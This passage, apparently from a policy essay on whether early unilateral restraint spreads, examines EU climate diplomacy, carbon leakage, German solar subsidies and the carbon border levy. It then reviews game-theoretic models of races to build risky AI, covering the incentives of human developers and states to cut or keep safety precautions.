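Other governments had reason to doubt that the EU would deliver the extra ten percentage points even if they met the condition. Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands supported deeper cuts, but Italy and Poland led the opposition, and the EU's common position required consensus. The offer contained no formula for comparing countries' efforts, so a government that thought it had done enough could not be sure that Poland would agree. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament complained in *UN climate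 talks* that the offer's conditions were unclear.

Curtin blames the EU's tactics. The other parties knew what it would do, so they did not need to negotiate with it, and they rightly suspected that it would sign almost any deal rather than admit failure. He advised it to leave the 30 per cent out of its formal pledge, attach strict conditions to its climate aid, and use access to its market as leverage. The EU was China's biggest trading partner, so access was worth far more to China than 1.4 per cent of world emissions.

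Groen and colleagues doubt that better tactics would have achieved much on emissions targets. The EU already had the most ambitious position at the talks, and they see little reason to think that even a united EU could have changed the American or Chinese position. They criticize the EU instead for alienating island states and poor countries that might have been its allies, by proposing to replace the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that bound only developed countries. At the Cancún summit a year later, the EU accepted that the protocol might continue, built a coalition with such countries, and achieved more of its aims. But it had also lowered those aims, and Groen and colleagues make no claim about which change explains its greater success.

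Purvis and Stevenson (2010) give a more pessimistic account in *Rethinking Climate Diplomacy*. They ask whether larger cuts and more money from Europe and America would have changed China's position, and answer "almost certainly no". In their view, China was willing to limit the growth of its emissions but had never wanted an international system that could inspect and enforce its promises. Purvis had been a senior American climate negotiator, and the two wrote within months of the summit and inferred China's motives from its conduct. Still, that conduct is hard to explain as an attempt to get a better offer. According to Curtin, China even insisted that developed countries delete their own goal of an 80 per cent cut by 2050. Combined with a limit on total world emissions, that goal would have fixed how much all other countries could emit.

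The Senate was the obstacle in the United States, because a climate law needed 60 votes there. Purvis and Stevenson counted about 40 senators strongly in favour, about 30 firmly opposed, and the rest undecided. The undecided were mostly Democrats from coal and manufacturing states and Republicans from the coasts. They worried about employers and voters at home, and a deeper European emissions cut would have done little for either.

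Several governments had also made their commitments conditional on other countries'. The EU offered to raise its emissions cut to 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable cuts. Those countries would not accept binding limits unless the United States and the large developing countries did. The United States would not accept them unless China did, and China refused. Conditional offers can support each other if all the conditions can be met at once, but here a single refusal was enough to stop them all.

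China announced its target the day after Obama announced the American one. This may not have been reciprocation, since both governments were preparing for the same summit, which gave every government a reason to announce something that autumn. Purvis and Stevenson attribute China's energy policies largely to worries about fuel supply, local pollution and industrial competitiveness. The summit may have affected the timing and wording of China's target more than the path of its emissions.

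The Kyoto negotiations had gone better for the EU. It proposed that developed countries cut emissions by 15 per cent, although it had no policies in place to achieve this. The United States first offered only to stabilise its emissions but eventually accepted a cut of 7 per cent, while Japan accepted 6 and the EU 8. The European proposal may well have led the United States to accept a larger cut. But the proposal was an opening bid rather than restraint already under way, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

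After Copenhagen, some European ministers still hoped to lead by example. In DW's *Climate priorities*, the French minister Jean-Louis Borloo argued that moving to a 30 per cent emissions cut could inspire China, India and the United States, and would give European firms an early advantage in new industries. The record of the talks contains little evidence that Europe's example inspired others. His industrial argument is better supported, although Chinese firms gained most from Europe's early spending on solar power.

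### How much production moved abroad

The EU's emissions trading system caps emissions from power stations and heavy industry. Firms must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can buy and sell allowances, which gives each tonne a price. Competitors outside the EU didn't have to pay that price.

The Commission's concern was carbon leakage. EUbusiness' *Analysis of options to move beyond 20% greenhouse gas emission reductions* (2010) defines this as the relocation of production from the EU to countries with laxer limits on carbon. Economists usually define it more broadly, as any rise in emissions abroad that a climate policy causes through markets. Relocation is one cause, but emissions abroad can also rise because Europe burns less coal, oil and gas, which lowers world prices for these fuels and leads other countries to burn more.

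Leakage is usually expressed as a percentage of the emissions cut at home. If European emissions fall by 100 tonnes and foreign emissions rise by 14 tonnes as a result, the rate is 14 per cent. Branger and Quirion pooled 25 studies in *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (2014) and found an average predicted rate of 14 per cent. Most estimates for policies without protection at the border lay between 5 and 25 per cent. The typical study simulates a group of economies, fits the simulation to trade in a particular year, and then adds a carbon price in some of the countries. The result depends heavily on assumptions about how easily buyers switch between domestic and foreign steel, and how strongly fuel prices respond to demand.

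Studies of what firms did have found much less relocation. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, studied companies that already operated in several parts of the world and so could move production without first building a business abroad. Their data covered 1,122 companies, 261 of them subject to the trading system. The companies had reported their emissions by region to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit, between 2007 and 2014. If the system had been driving production out of Europe, the regulated companies' emissions should have shifted towards their plants elsewhere.

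Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no evidence of such a shift, even towards countries with lax climate policies or within energy-intensive companies. Naegele and Zaklan reached a similar conclusion from trade flows in *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (2019). Colmer and colleagues compared regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (2024). The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14 to 16 per cent, with no detectable fall in economic activity and no sign that they had outsourced polluting production. These cuts make finding no leakage more informative, because a policy that didn't reduce emissions wouldn't cause leakage either.

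These results measure only part of what the models predict, so they don't refute the models. A company's accounts would not show that a power station in Asia burned more coal because European demand for it had fallen. A study of where multinationals emit would also miss sales lost to a foreign rival that never had a plant in Europe.

The policy was also mild in those years. The price of an allowance fell from about €25 to €8 in early 2009 and had recovered only to between €12 and €15 by the spring of 2010. Manufacturers exposed to foreign competition received most of their allowances free. At a price of €15, a plant that emits 100,000 tonnes and receives 90,000 free allowances pays €150,000 instead of €1.5 million. It still gains €15 for each tonne it avoids, because it can buy one fewer allowance or sell a spare one. But it loses the free allowances if it closes and moves abroad, which gives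 it a reason to stay.

The Commission expected that raising the emissions-reduction target from 20 to 30 per cent would cause little additional leakage as long as free allowances and access to international credits continued. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues limit their conclusion to modest differences in carbon prices. World Commerce Review's *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border* argues that the earlier findings may not hold as the EU tightens its cap. The carbon price briefly passed €100 in 2023, far above anything in the 2007–2014 data. The evidence therefore shows that an early mover can put a low carbon price on its industry, with compensation, without losing much business to rivals, but it provides little information about what would happen at €100 with no free allowances.

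### German solar subsidies and the price of panels

Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act took effect in April 2000. Anyone who installed solar panels could sell the electricity to the grid at a fixed price for twenty years, and the grid operator had to buy it. The price began at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times what electricity from a conventional power station was worth. Electricity customers paid the difference through their bills. Each year the law lowered the price for new installations, but owners of existing panels kept their original price.

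One kilowatt of panels in Germany produces roughly 900 kilowatt-hours a year, which earned about €460 at the original rate, or €9,200 over the twenty years. A bank could lend against that income because it didn't depend on the market price of electricity or on next year's budget. After parliament improved the terms in 2004, installations rose quickly, and Germans added more than 7 gigawatts each year from 2010 to 2012. By the end of 2012, Germany had about a third of the world's solar capacity.

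Chinese manufacturers met much of this demand. Suntech, founded in Wuxi in 2001, and the companies that followed it built factories largely for export, when hardly anyone in China was buying panels. By May 2010, the Commission reported, China and Taiwan were making most of the world's panels, and panel prices had halved in a few years. When Germany, Spain and Italy later reduced their subsidies, Chinese manufacturers had far more capacity than Europe could absorb. China had introduced its own national solar tariff in 2011, and within a few years it was the largest market as well as the largest producer.

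In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik examined why solar panels became cheaper. They split the cost of a panel into components, such as the amount of silicon it uses, the price of silicon, the efficiency of the cells and the size of the factory. They then calculated how much each had contributed to the decline, and linked it to research, larger scale or experience in production. Costs fell by about 97 per cent between 1980 and 2012, and they attributed around 60 per cent of the decline to policies that expanded the market. Those policies include Japan's and America's as well as Germany's, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of German demand. Much of the policies' effect came through research that private firms undertook because they expected to sell more panels.

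Germany's own contribution to the fall in solar panel prices is hard to isolate. Prices have historically fallen by roughly 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative production. If Germany had installed nothing by the end of 2012 and everyone else had installed as much as they did, the world total would have been a third lower. Assuming that extra production causes the whole of the price fall, panels would then have cost about 14 per cent more, which is a modest difference. A much larger effect is plausible only if German demand also led others to act, for example by persuading Chinese investors to build big factories, or Spain and Italy to copy the tariff. This calculation leaves out both responses, and some of the price fall it attributes to production may have come from laboratory improvements.

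*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2023) estimates a model of how solar manufacturers compete and how they invest in better panels when they expect more sales. In the model, subsidies to buyers raised global solar adoption by 49 per cent between 2010 and 2015, before counting the innovation they induced. Counting that innovation increased the environmental benefits by at least 22 per cent. A subsidy in one country also raised adoption in others, because manufacturers sell the same improved panels everywhere. This is the cross-border effect that matters for a first mover, although the estimate of its size depends on how well the model captures the companies' plans.

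Some accounts give Germany less credit. American, Japanese and Australian laboratories had worked on silicon cells for decades before the German law, and several founders of the Chinese industry trained in Australia. Chinese cities and state banks then supplied subsidies, along with cheap land and credit. *Ray of Hope? China and the Rise of Solar Energy*, by Banares-Sanchez and colleagues, compares Chinese cities that adopted solar subsidies with cities that did not, and finds that support for production and innovation led to more output and more patents.

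German demand and Chinese industrial policy probably reinforced each other. Chinese officials would have had little reason to finance panel factories in 2005 without foreign buyers. If they had not financed them, German customers would have paid more for fewer panels, and the rest of the world would have waited longer for cheap ones. If each was needed for most of the result, there is no single correct way to divide the credit into percentages. Germany's guaranteed market came before the Chinese factories reached a large scale, which supports counting it as one of the causes.

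Places with no obligation to the EU then bought solar panels because they were cheap, not to reciprocate its climate policy. Pakistan had no binding duty to cut its emissions, yet it imported around 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, largely because its grid electricity was expensive and unreliable. Texas became one of America's leading solar producers under a state government with little interest in climate policy.

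Germany's solar policy was an investment rather than restraint, since customers paid for it but nobody had to emit less. It may have done little to reduce European emissions at first, because German power stations were under the EU's emissions cap. When solar power displaced coal, other firms could use the allowances that the coal plants no longer needed. Later reforms weakened this effect by cancelling some of the surplus allowances.

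The case is still relevant to early restraint because it produced a large spillover, through a product that improved as more people bought it. The gain to the first mover was much less certain. Q-Cells, once one of the world's largest makers of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012, and from 2013 to 2018 the EU restricted imports of Chinese panels to protect its remaining manufacturers.

### The levy on imported carbon

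Curtin's advice to use access to the European market took more than a decade to become policy. In its 2010 briefing, the Commission had already mentioned bringing imports into the emissions trading system, while warning that this would need careful design to comply with world trade rules. The eventual policy, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023, importers only had to report the emissions from making these goods. For goods imported since the definitive phase began in January 2026, they must buy certificates at the price of European allowances, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. Sales of certificates for 2026 imports start in February 2027.

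The levy changes what a foreign government gains by pricing carbon at home. The table illustrates this with hypothetical figures for a tonne of steel whose production releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an EU allowance costs €80. It assumes that the levy applies in full, as it will from 2034.

| Carbon price in the exporting country | Paid to its own government | Paid to the EU | Total carbon cost |
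|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €160 | €160 |
| €30 per tonne of CO₂ | €60 | €100 | €160 |
| €80 per tonne of CO₂ | €160 | €0 | €160 |

Without the levy, a home carbon price of €30 would add €60 to the cost of the exported tonne, and the steelmaker might lose the European sale to a competitor that paid nothing. With the full levy, the exporter pays €160 whether or not its home government prices carbon. That government can therefore collect €60 that would otherwise go to the EU, without making the steel more expensive for a European buyer.

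In 2026 the incentive is much weaker, because European steelmakers still get most of their allowances free and importers get a matching discount. This year the discount is 97.5 per cent of a benchmark for efficient production. If the benchmark for this steel is 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the importer owes certificates for 2 − (0.975 × 1.5), or about 0.54 tonnes, which cost €43. A carbon price in the exporting country could save at most that amount. If the plant emitted only 1.5 tonnes, the certificates would cost just €3. The discount shrinks each year until it disappears in 2034.

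The incentive also depends on how much a country sells to Europe. Suppose it makes 100 tonnes of this steel and exports ten of them to the EU. A carbon price of €30 on all its steel raises €6,000. Even under the full levy, only €600 of that would otherwise have gone to the EU. The other €5,400 falls on steel sold at home or in markets where rivals may pay no carbon price. Exporters can also reduce the levy more easily, without lowering emissions, by sending their cleanest steel to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

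The levy is a better-designed condition than the 30 per cent offer. It applies to each shipment, it needs no agreement on what counts as comparable effort, and a country that matches European policy keeps the revenue. The threat is also more credible because the EU can keep charging the levy without relaxing its own climate policy. But exporters see the levy as a tax imposed by a foreign power, and they can react to the imposition as well as to the price.

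Several of the EU's trading partners have moved towards carbon pricing. Brazil adopted a law for an emissions trading system in December 2024. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in March 2025. Turkey, which sends around 40 per cent of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for an emissions trading system. India has been preparing a carbon market based on emissions per unit of output. Britain plans its own border levy from January 2027 and has agreed to work towards linking its carbon market with the EU's.

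The levy's influence is clearest in Turkey, where exporters stood to lose most and the government openly worried about the cost to them. The evidence is weaker for China, which had planned to add heavy industry to its carbon market long before the EU adopted the levy. China's early rules also gave steelmakers most of their allowances free, leaving them little carbon cost to deduct at the European border. If China charges for more allowances as the EU's discount shrinks, that would be stronger evidence that the levy is affecting its choices.

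Other partners have fought the measure or sought exceptions. Russia began a dispute at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and India's trade minister threatened retaliation the same year. India did not win an exemption in the trade agreement it concluded with the EU in January 2026, but the EU assured it that it would receive any flexibility granted to others. In August 2025 the Commission promised the United States, which has no national carbon price, that it would work on more flexible treatment for American exporters. As the definitive phase began, China's commerce ministry called the levy's default emission values discriminatory and said it would take the steps needed to protect Chinese interests.

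These reactions make concessions tempting, but each concession would weaken other countries' reason to price carbon. If the EU exempted a country with no carbon price because it had threatened EU car exports, others would learn that they could seek exemptions by making threats instead of pricing carbon. Russia's complaint poses a different risk. A ruling against the levy could force the EU to change it or accept retaliation that trade law permits.

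The EU seems inclined to use more of this kind of pressure. Cyprus Mail's *EU rethinks climate diplomacy after bruising COP30 summit, document shows* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an internal EU document written after the UN summit in Brazil in November 2025. The summit had produced no new global commitment to cut emissions faster, and EU governments had considered walking out. The document discussed using trade, finance and development aid as leverage in future negotiations, whereas sixteen years earlier the EU had relied mainly on the size of its own promised cut.

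### Whether national climate policies spread

Copenhagen, the solar tariffs and the border levy are single episodes, and each has several possible explanations. Some researchers have instead studied many countries to see whether a government becomes more likely to adopt a climate policy after others have done so.

Fankhauser, Gennaioli and Collins examined climate laws in 66 countries and territories in *Do international factors influence the passage of climate change legislation?* (2016). The number of such laws in major economies had risen from fewer than 40 in 1997 to almost 500 by the end of 2013. They found that countries were considerably more likely to legislate when similar laws had passed elsewhere. The Kyoto Protocol seemed to affect legislation only in countries with obligations under it. Countries that hosted a climate summit tended to pass more laws afterwards.

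A count of climate laws treats a binding cap and a new advisory committee alike. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff therefore looked only at carbon taxes and emissions trading in *Global benefits of the international diffusion of carbon pricing policies* (2023). They found that adoption in one country helped explain later adoption in others. In their simulations, most countries' policies could avoid more emissions abroad through imitation than at home. If that is right, a forecast that counts only domestic cuts misses more than half the benefit of those countries' policies.

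Here too, imitation is hard to separate from common causes. Countries that adopt carbon prices within a few years of one another may have hired the same advisers, taken the same development loans, or responded to the same summit. Researchers can control for income and year, but not for every influence that similar countries share. A stronger test would compare countries that were equally ready to act but differed by chance in how much they knew about a neighbour's policy, but such pairs are rare.

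The simulated gains also assume that a carbon price cuts emissions in the countries that copy it. Many governments begin with a low price and generous exemptions, as the EU did, and some never strengthen the policy. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014, while the European system it had planned to join was still running.

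## Models of a race to build a risky technology

In a race to build a risky technology, the first to succeed gets a prize, such as a military advantage or control of a market, and a competitor can go faster by skipping tests and other precautions. If one competitor holds back, its rivals face less danger from it, but they also have a better chance of winning the prize. Countries that emit the same gas share the damage, but none of them wins anything by emitting first.

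*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) sets out an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins without one. The term *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

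Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the front-runner leads by 0.3, and enmity is 0.6. If the front-runner chooses a safety level of *s*, the laggard can win by choosing a level just under *s* − 0.3, for a payoff of almost *s* − 0.3. If it lets the front-runner win, it gets 0.4*s*. The laggard therefore does better by overtaking when *s* is above 0.5. In the safest stable outcome, the front-runner chooses 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster. More generally, the front-runner's highest stable safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so narrower leads and greater enmity make the race more dangerous.

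All the teams choose their safety levels at the same time, so none can respond to another's restraint. If the front-runner in the example chose first and could not change its mind, a little restraint would make the race more dangerous, but a lot would make it safer. If it raised its safety level to 0.6, the laggard would win with a level just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster would rise to 70 per cent. If it chose 1, the laggard would win with a level just under 0.7, and the chance would fall to 30 per cent. The laggard takes only as much risk as it needs to win, so a very cautious front-runner lets it win fairly safely. But choosing 1 would cut the front-runner's payoff from 0.5 to 0.28, so it would need a motive that the model leaves out.

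According to *Racing to the Precipice*, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about the other teams can also increase it. For example, a front-runner that learns how narrow its lead is has a reason to cut safety to protect it. This is a problem for an actor that shows restraint first, because its rivals can respond only if they can see that restraint, and the same openness may show them how close the race is.

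### When a follower cuts safety

The laggard in that example can be sure of winning if it cuts safety far enough. More often, a rival can only improve its chances. It then gains by cutting safety if

(gain in its chance of winning) × (value of the prize) > (added chance of disaster) × (loss from a disaster).

In a constructed example, the prize is worth 100 to the follower and a disaster would mean a loss of 150. Cutting safety raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, so it adds 0.10 × 150, or 15, to the follower's expected loss. The table shows what the follower does in four situations.

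| Situation | Gain in chance of winning | Value of that gain | Cost of added risk | Follower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rival, front-runner races | 0.05 | 5 | 15 | Stay safe |
| Close rival, front-runner slows | 0.30 | 30 | 15 | Cut safety |
| Distant rival, front-runner slows | 0.03 | 3 | 15 | Stay safe |
| Close rival, front-runner slows and the danger looks greater | 0.30 | 30 | 37.5 | Stay safe |

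While the front-runner races, it will probably win whatever a close rival does, so the rival has little to gain by cutting safety. Once the front-runner slows, cutting safety could win the rival the race. The rival then takes a risk it would have refused before, even though it values the prize and fears a disaster as much as it did. A distant rival doesn't cut safety, because it would probably lose anyway.

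In the last row, the close rival also takes the slowdown as a signal that cutting safety would add 25 percentage points to the chance of disaster instead of 10. This raises its expected loss from cutting safety to 37.5. Any estimate above 20 points would deter it. If its estimate rises only to 18, the expected loss is 27, and it still cuts safety.

The front-runner can also reduce the temptation by remaining ready to speed up. Suppose it has a 70 per cent chance of noticing the close rival's safety cut in time to resume racing. The rival's expected gain in its chance of winning is then 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.125. That gain is worth 12.5, so the rival does not cut safety. If the chance of noticing is only 50 per cent, the gain is worth 17.5, and the rival cuts safety.

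The table uses the same loss from added risk whether or not the front-runner races. If a racing front-runner had a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster by itself, the rival's carelessness would matter only in the other 60 per cent of cases, and its expected loss would be 9 instead of 15. The front-runner's restraint would then raise the close rival's loss from 9 to 15, but it would also raise its gain from 5 to 30, so the rival would still cut safety.

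### Distant rivals and close ones

A rival that is far behind may drop out of a race. Economists have studied this effect in patent races, where research costs money and only the winner gets the patent. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, cite models from the 1980s in which firms watch one another's progress and respond to it. If staying in the race costs a firm 10 and the patent is worth 100, the firm should stay only if its chance of winning is above 10 per cent. If the front-runner slows down and a laggard's chance rises from 4 to 15 per cent, the laggard returns to the race, but if the chance rises only to 8 per cent, the laggard stays out. A front-runner with a large lead can therefore slow down somewhat without bringing the laggard back. But research in these models endangers nobody, so the models do not show how carelessly a returning laggard would behave.

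The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a different result about distant rivals. In its model, two states each decide once, at the same time, whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or to pause for safety. A state that pauses can still win, but is less likely to if its rival races. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the technology, which would harm both states equally. In the case labelled "Subversion", the front-runner is far enough ahead to pause, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking.

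The model's formulas show how bad a loss of control must be before a state pauses. In one of the main illustrations, the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. If two states are equally capable, a state will match its rival's pause when losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If its rival races, it will pause only when losing control is at least 8.9 times as bad. One state's pause therefore strengthens the other's reason to pause, which makes their choices strategic complements.

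Suppose the front-runner would win 95 per cent of the time if both states raced or both paused. The laggard would then match a pause only if losing control were at least 3.9 times as bad as winning is good. If losing control were three times as bad, a rival with an even chance of winning would also pause, but a laggard this far behind would race.

In the constructed example, by contrast, the close rival cut safety and the distant one did not. The results differ because a losing project can cause a disaster in the example, whereas only the winner can in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The distant rival in the example would add 10 percentage points of risk by cutting safety, even though it would probably lose. In the Roussel model, a distant laggard that sprints past a paused front-runner raises its chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent and adds less than 3 points of risk. An equally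 advanced rival that sprints raises its chance from 50 to 82 per cent but adds 12 points of risk. The distant laggard therefore accepts less risk for each point it gains. To predict how a distant rival will use its pause, a front-runner needs to know whether a losing project can still cause a disaster, for instance during testing.

A pause could also change how dangerous the laggard thinks the technology is. With the same numbers, a laggard that thinks losing control is more than 4.2 times as bad as winning is good will match a pause however far behind it is. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states already agree on how bad losing control would be, so a pause doesn't change either state's view in their model. They argue separately that the perceived harm has been rising since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and government summits. These show concern, but they are little evidence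 of how much advantage a government would give up.

### When catching up makes a rival more careful

A rival that falls behind may have to choose between losing and using a technology it does not understand. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), analyses this choice. In its model, two states gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, they see how much the other knows, then simultaneously choose whether to deploy or wait. If a state deploys the most powerful version it can build, it is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. Both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

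In one of their numerical illustrations, a state that deploys technology at the limit of its knowledge has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a state that deploys one level below that limit has a 1 per cent chance. A laggard will accept the 11 per cent risk if it is desperate to win and its inferior technology has a reasonable chance of success. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at a 1 per cent risk, so the race becomes safer. A laggard that cares less about losing, or whose technology is too weak to win, waits while it is behind. Once it catches up, both states deploy technology one level below their limit, so the race becomes more dangerous.

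A front-runner that waits gives the laggard more time to catch up. If the laggard is hostile and capable, waiting may eventually reduce the danger, although the laggard may gamble before it catches up. If the laggard is weak or less hostile, waiting may create a contest. In the constructed example, the close rival could gain speed only by cutting safety, so it became more dangerous when the front-runner slowed. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard can also catch up by learning, and what it learns makes the technology safer to use.

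The front-runner's willingness to wait depends on what it expects to happen if the laggard catches up. If it expects both states to be cautious at that point, it loses less by letting the laggard catch up, so it can wait. If it expects both to deploy their most powerful versions, it has more reason to deploy early. Stafford and colleagues add that it may even deploy to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

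They also find that safer technology can make the race more dangerous. In an illustration with low enmity, when one state is ahead, both hold back if deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20 per cent. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both deploy it. Safety research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore increase the chance that the race ends in disaster. A first mover that shares its safety research makes it easier for its rivals to be careful, but it may also make them willing to deploy something they had considered too dangerous. Large safety improvements avoid this problem because they make even a full deployment fairly safe. These results describe the least dangerous equilibrium for each set of numbers, and real rivals may do worse.

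### Why unlike rivals choose the same level of safety

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) shows why one company's extra caution can fail to reduce the danger if the least careful competitor determines the risk. In the paper's model, all competitors simultaneously choose how tightly to restrict their own version of a technology. Looser restrictions make a version more powerful, which improves that competitor's chance of winning the prize. But if anyone's version exceeds an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

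In this model, a competitor that is more careful than the least careful one lowers its chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it does better to loosen its restrictions to match. In equilibrium, all the competitors choose the same level of safety, even if they differ in how much they value winning. The competitor that values winning most determines which levels are stable, because it has the strongest reason to drop below the shared level.

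Several levels of restriction can be equilibria. If everyone else has dropped all restrictions, nobody gains by keeping theirs, even if everyone would prefer a safer outcome. Polborn remarks that if the competitors moved in sequence, only the best of these equilibria would remain. A first mover can therefore lead the others away from needless recklessness, much as it can in an assurance game.

The first mover can also reduce the danger further, but this leaves it worse off. Polborn gives an example in which the chance of catastrophe rises in proportion to the power of the most powerful version. If there are two competitors, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and a technical edge has a moderate effect on who wins, the best equilibrium carries a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the first mover instead binds itself to a version that would carry a 4 per cent chance,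 the follower does best with one that carries about 5.4 per cent, because it needs less power to beat a weaker opponent. The overall danger falls by about a fifth. But if there is no catastrophe, the follower now wins 71 per cent of the time instead of half, and the first mover is worse off.

If a technical edge matters ten times as much in Polborn's formula, the chance of catastrophe rises to 42 per cent with two competitors but is only 21 per cent with ten. A competitor in a crowded field gains less from a small edge because it still has many others to beat, yet a catastrophe would harm it nearly as much as in a smaller field. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can increase the danger, but in their model the risk depends only on the winner's safety. It is therefore unclear whether a first mover should prefer one rival or many.

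### Copying a rival's safety

In the single-round models, a rival can't reward restraint later. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, studied whether reciprocity works in races with many rounds. In each round, two developers simultaneously choose whether to follow safety precautions. A developer that ignores them saves their cost and, in the main examples, advances 1.5 steps instead of one, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Each round brings a small benefit, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

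Some developers in the model always act safely and others never do. A third group is conditionally safe, acting safely in the first round and then copying the other developer's previous move. Developers tend to imitate strategies that have earned more, rather than work out their best response. Han and colleagues calculate how common each strategy becomes in the long run.

Conditional safety does not help in a short race. With a prize of 10,000 and 100 steps to complete, the prize is worth 100 a step, while the benefit from each round is only 4. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one falls half a step behind in the first round. It then cuts safety too, but since both now move at the same speed, it never catches up and loses the whole prize. Even if unsafe development leads to disaster 75 per cent of the time, 81 per cent of developers end up ignoring precautions. The safe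 strategies take over only when the risk is even higher, and at those levels conditional safety does no better than unconditional safety.

If the same race has a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 a step, so the benefits along the way matter more than finishing first. A conditionally safe developer loses little by being safe in the first round and can then stop an unsafe opponent from gaining further ground. Safe behaviour becomes more common than unsafe behaviour. Conditional safety also does better than unconditional safety when unsafe work is hard to detect, because a developer that always follows precautions is at a disadvantage in every round.

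This matches the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where restraint is worthwhile only if the future matters enough. It also suggests that a first mover's restraint is less likely to spread once rivals believe the finish is near, even if they are wrong. But Han and colleagues assume that a disaster hurts only the unsafe developer. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) criticises the evolutionary approach for leaving out strategic choice and for assuming that selection can eliminate unsafe developers. If one developer's accident also ruins its careful rivals, they may not survive for others to imitate.

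### Slowing down while a rival catches up

Fudenberg and Koh published their own model in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. In the model, two firms see each other's capabilities and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm can develop AI at full speed. When the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk can grow as the gap widens. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

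Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which they eventually advance together at the speed of safety research. They summarise the danger of racing as a single rate. In one illustration, when this rate is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing. When it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a front-runner would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria, so the result depends on what each firm expects of the other.

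In one illustration of a slowdown, the danger is 0.9 and a front-runner with a small lead is level with safety research. If it expects the follower to catch up and then slow too, it slows to keep pace with safety research, and the race becomes permanently safe. If it expects the follower to race forever, it races from the start. That earns it 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3396 for slowing until the follower catches up and then racing again. The front-runner's choice depends on the follower's expected response, since the danger and the technology are the same in both cases.

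The follower moves fast at first in both cases. In the pacing equilibrium, it closes the gap before joining the front-runner in restraint, because it would otherwise be holding back while still earning less. A rival that uses a pause to catch up may therefore still slow down later. An observer could not tell whether it will until the two firms draw level, so an early judgment about a pause is unreliable.

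A front-runner will not always offer a rival this chance. If the most advanced systems are already far ahead of safety research, the front-runner may prefer to race forever, because waiting for the research to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth while the danger continued. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, partly because firms that keep to its speed give up less growth. A first mover that funds safety research others can use could therefore reduce the growth every firm gives up by showing restraint later, although the model treats the speed of that research as fixed.

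Secrecy makes pacing harder. Firms may develop powerful systems internally long before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. If the danger is constant at 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, and the other numbers are the same as in the illustration, permanent pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm. Racing is worth 0.345 if the rival responds at once, but 0.417 if it never finds out. Firms therefore keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. If the danger is high enough, they keep pacing however long the delay is, because racing is unattractive even when the rival never notices.

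All this assumes that the firms can judge the danger and that they care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a firm that also cared about the harm to society would find pacing more attractive. A firm that underestimated the danger would find pacing less attractive, and its rival's restraint would have to change its estimate of the danger as well as its incentives.

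### Trading knowledge for restraint

A front-runner can also offer a laggard something in return for staying out of the race. In Stafford and Trager's model, two states decide in each period whether to do research. They then learn whether either has made a discovery or caused an accident that harms both, and the more advanced state decides how much knowledge to share. At some unknown point, one state reaches transformative AI, which brings it a lasting benefit and does lasting harm to the other.

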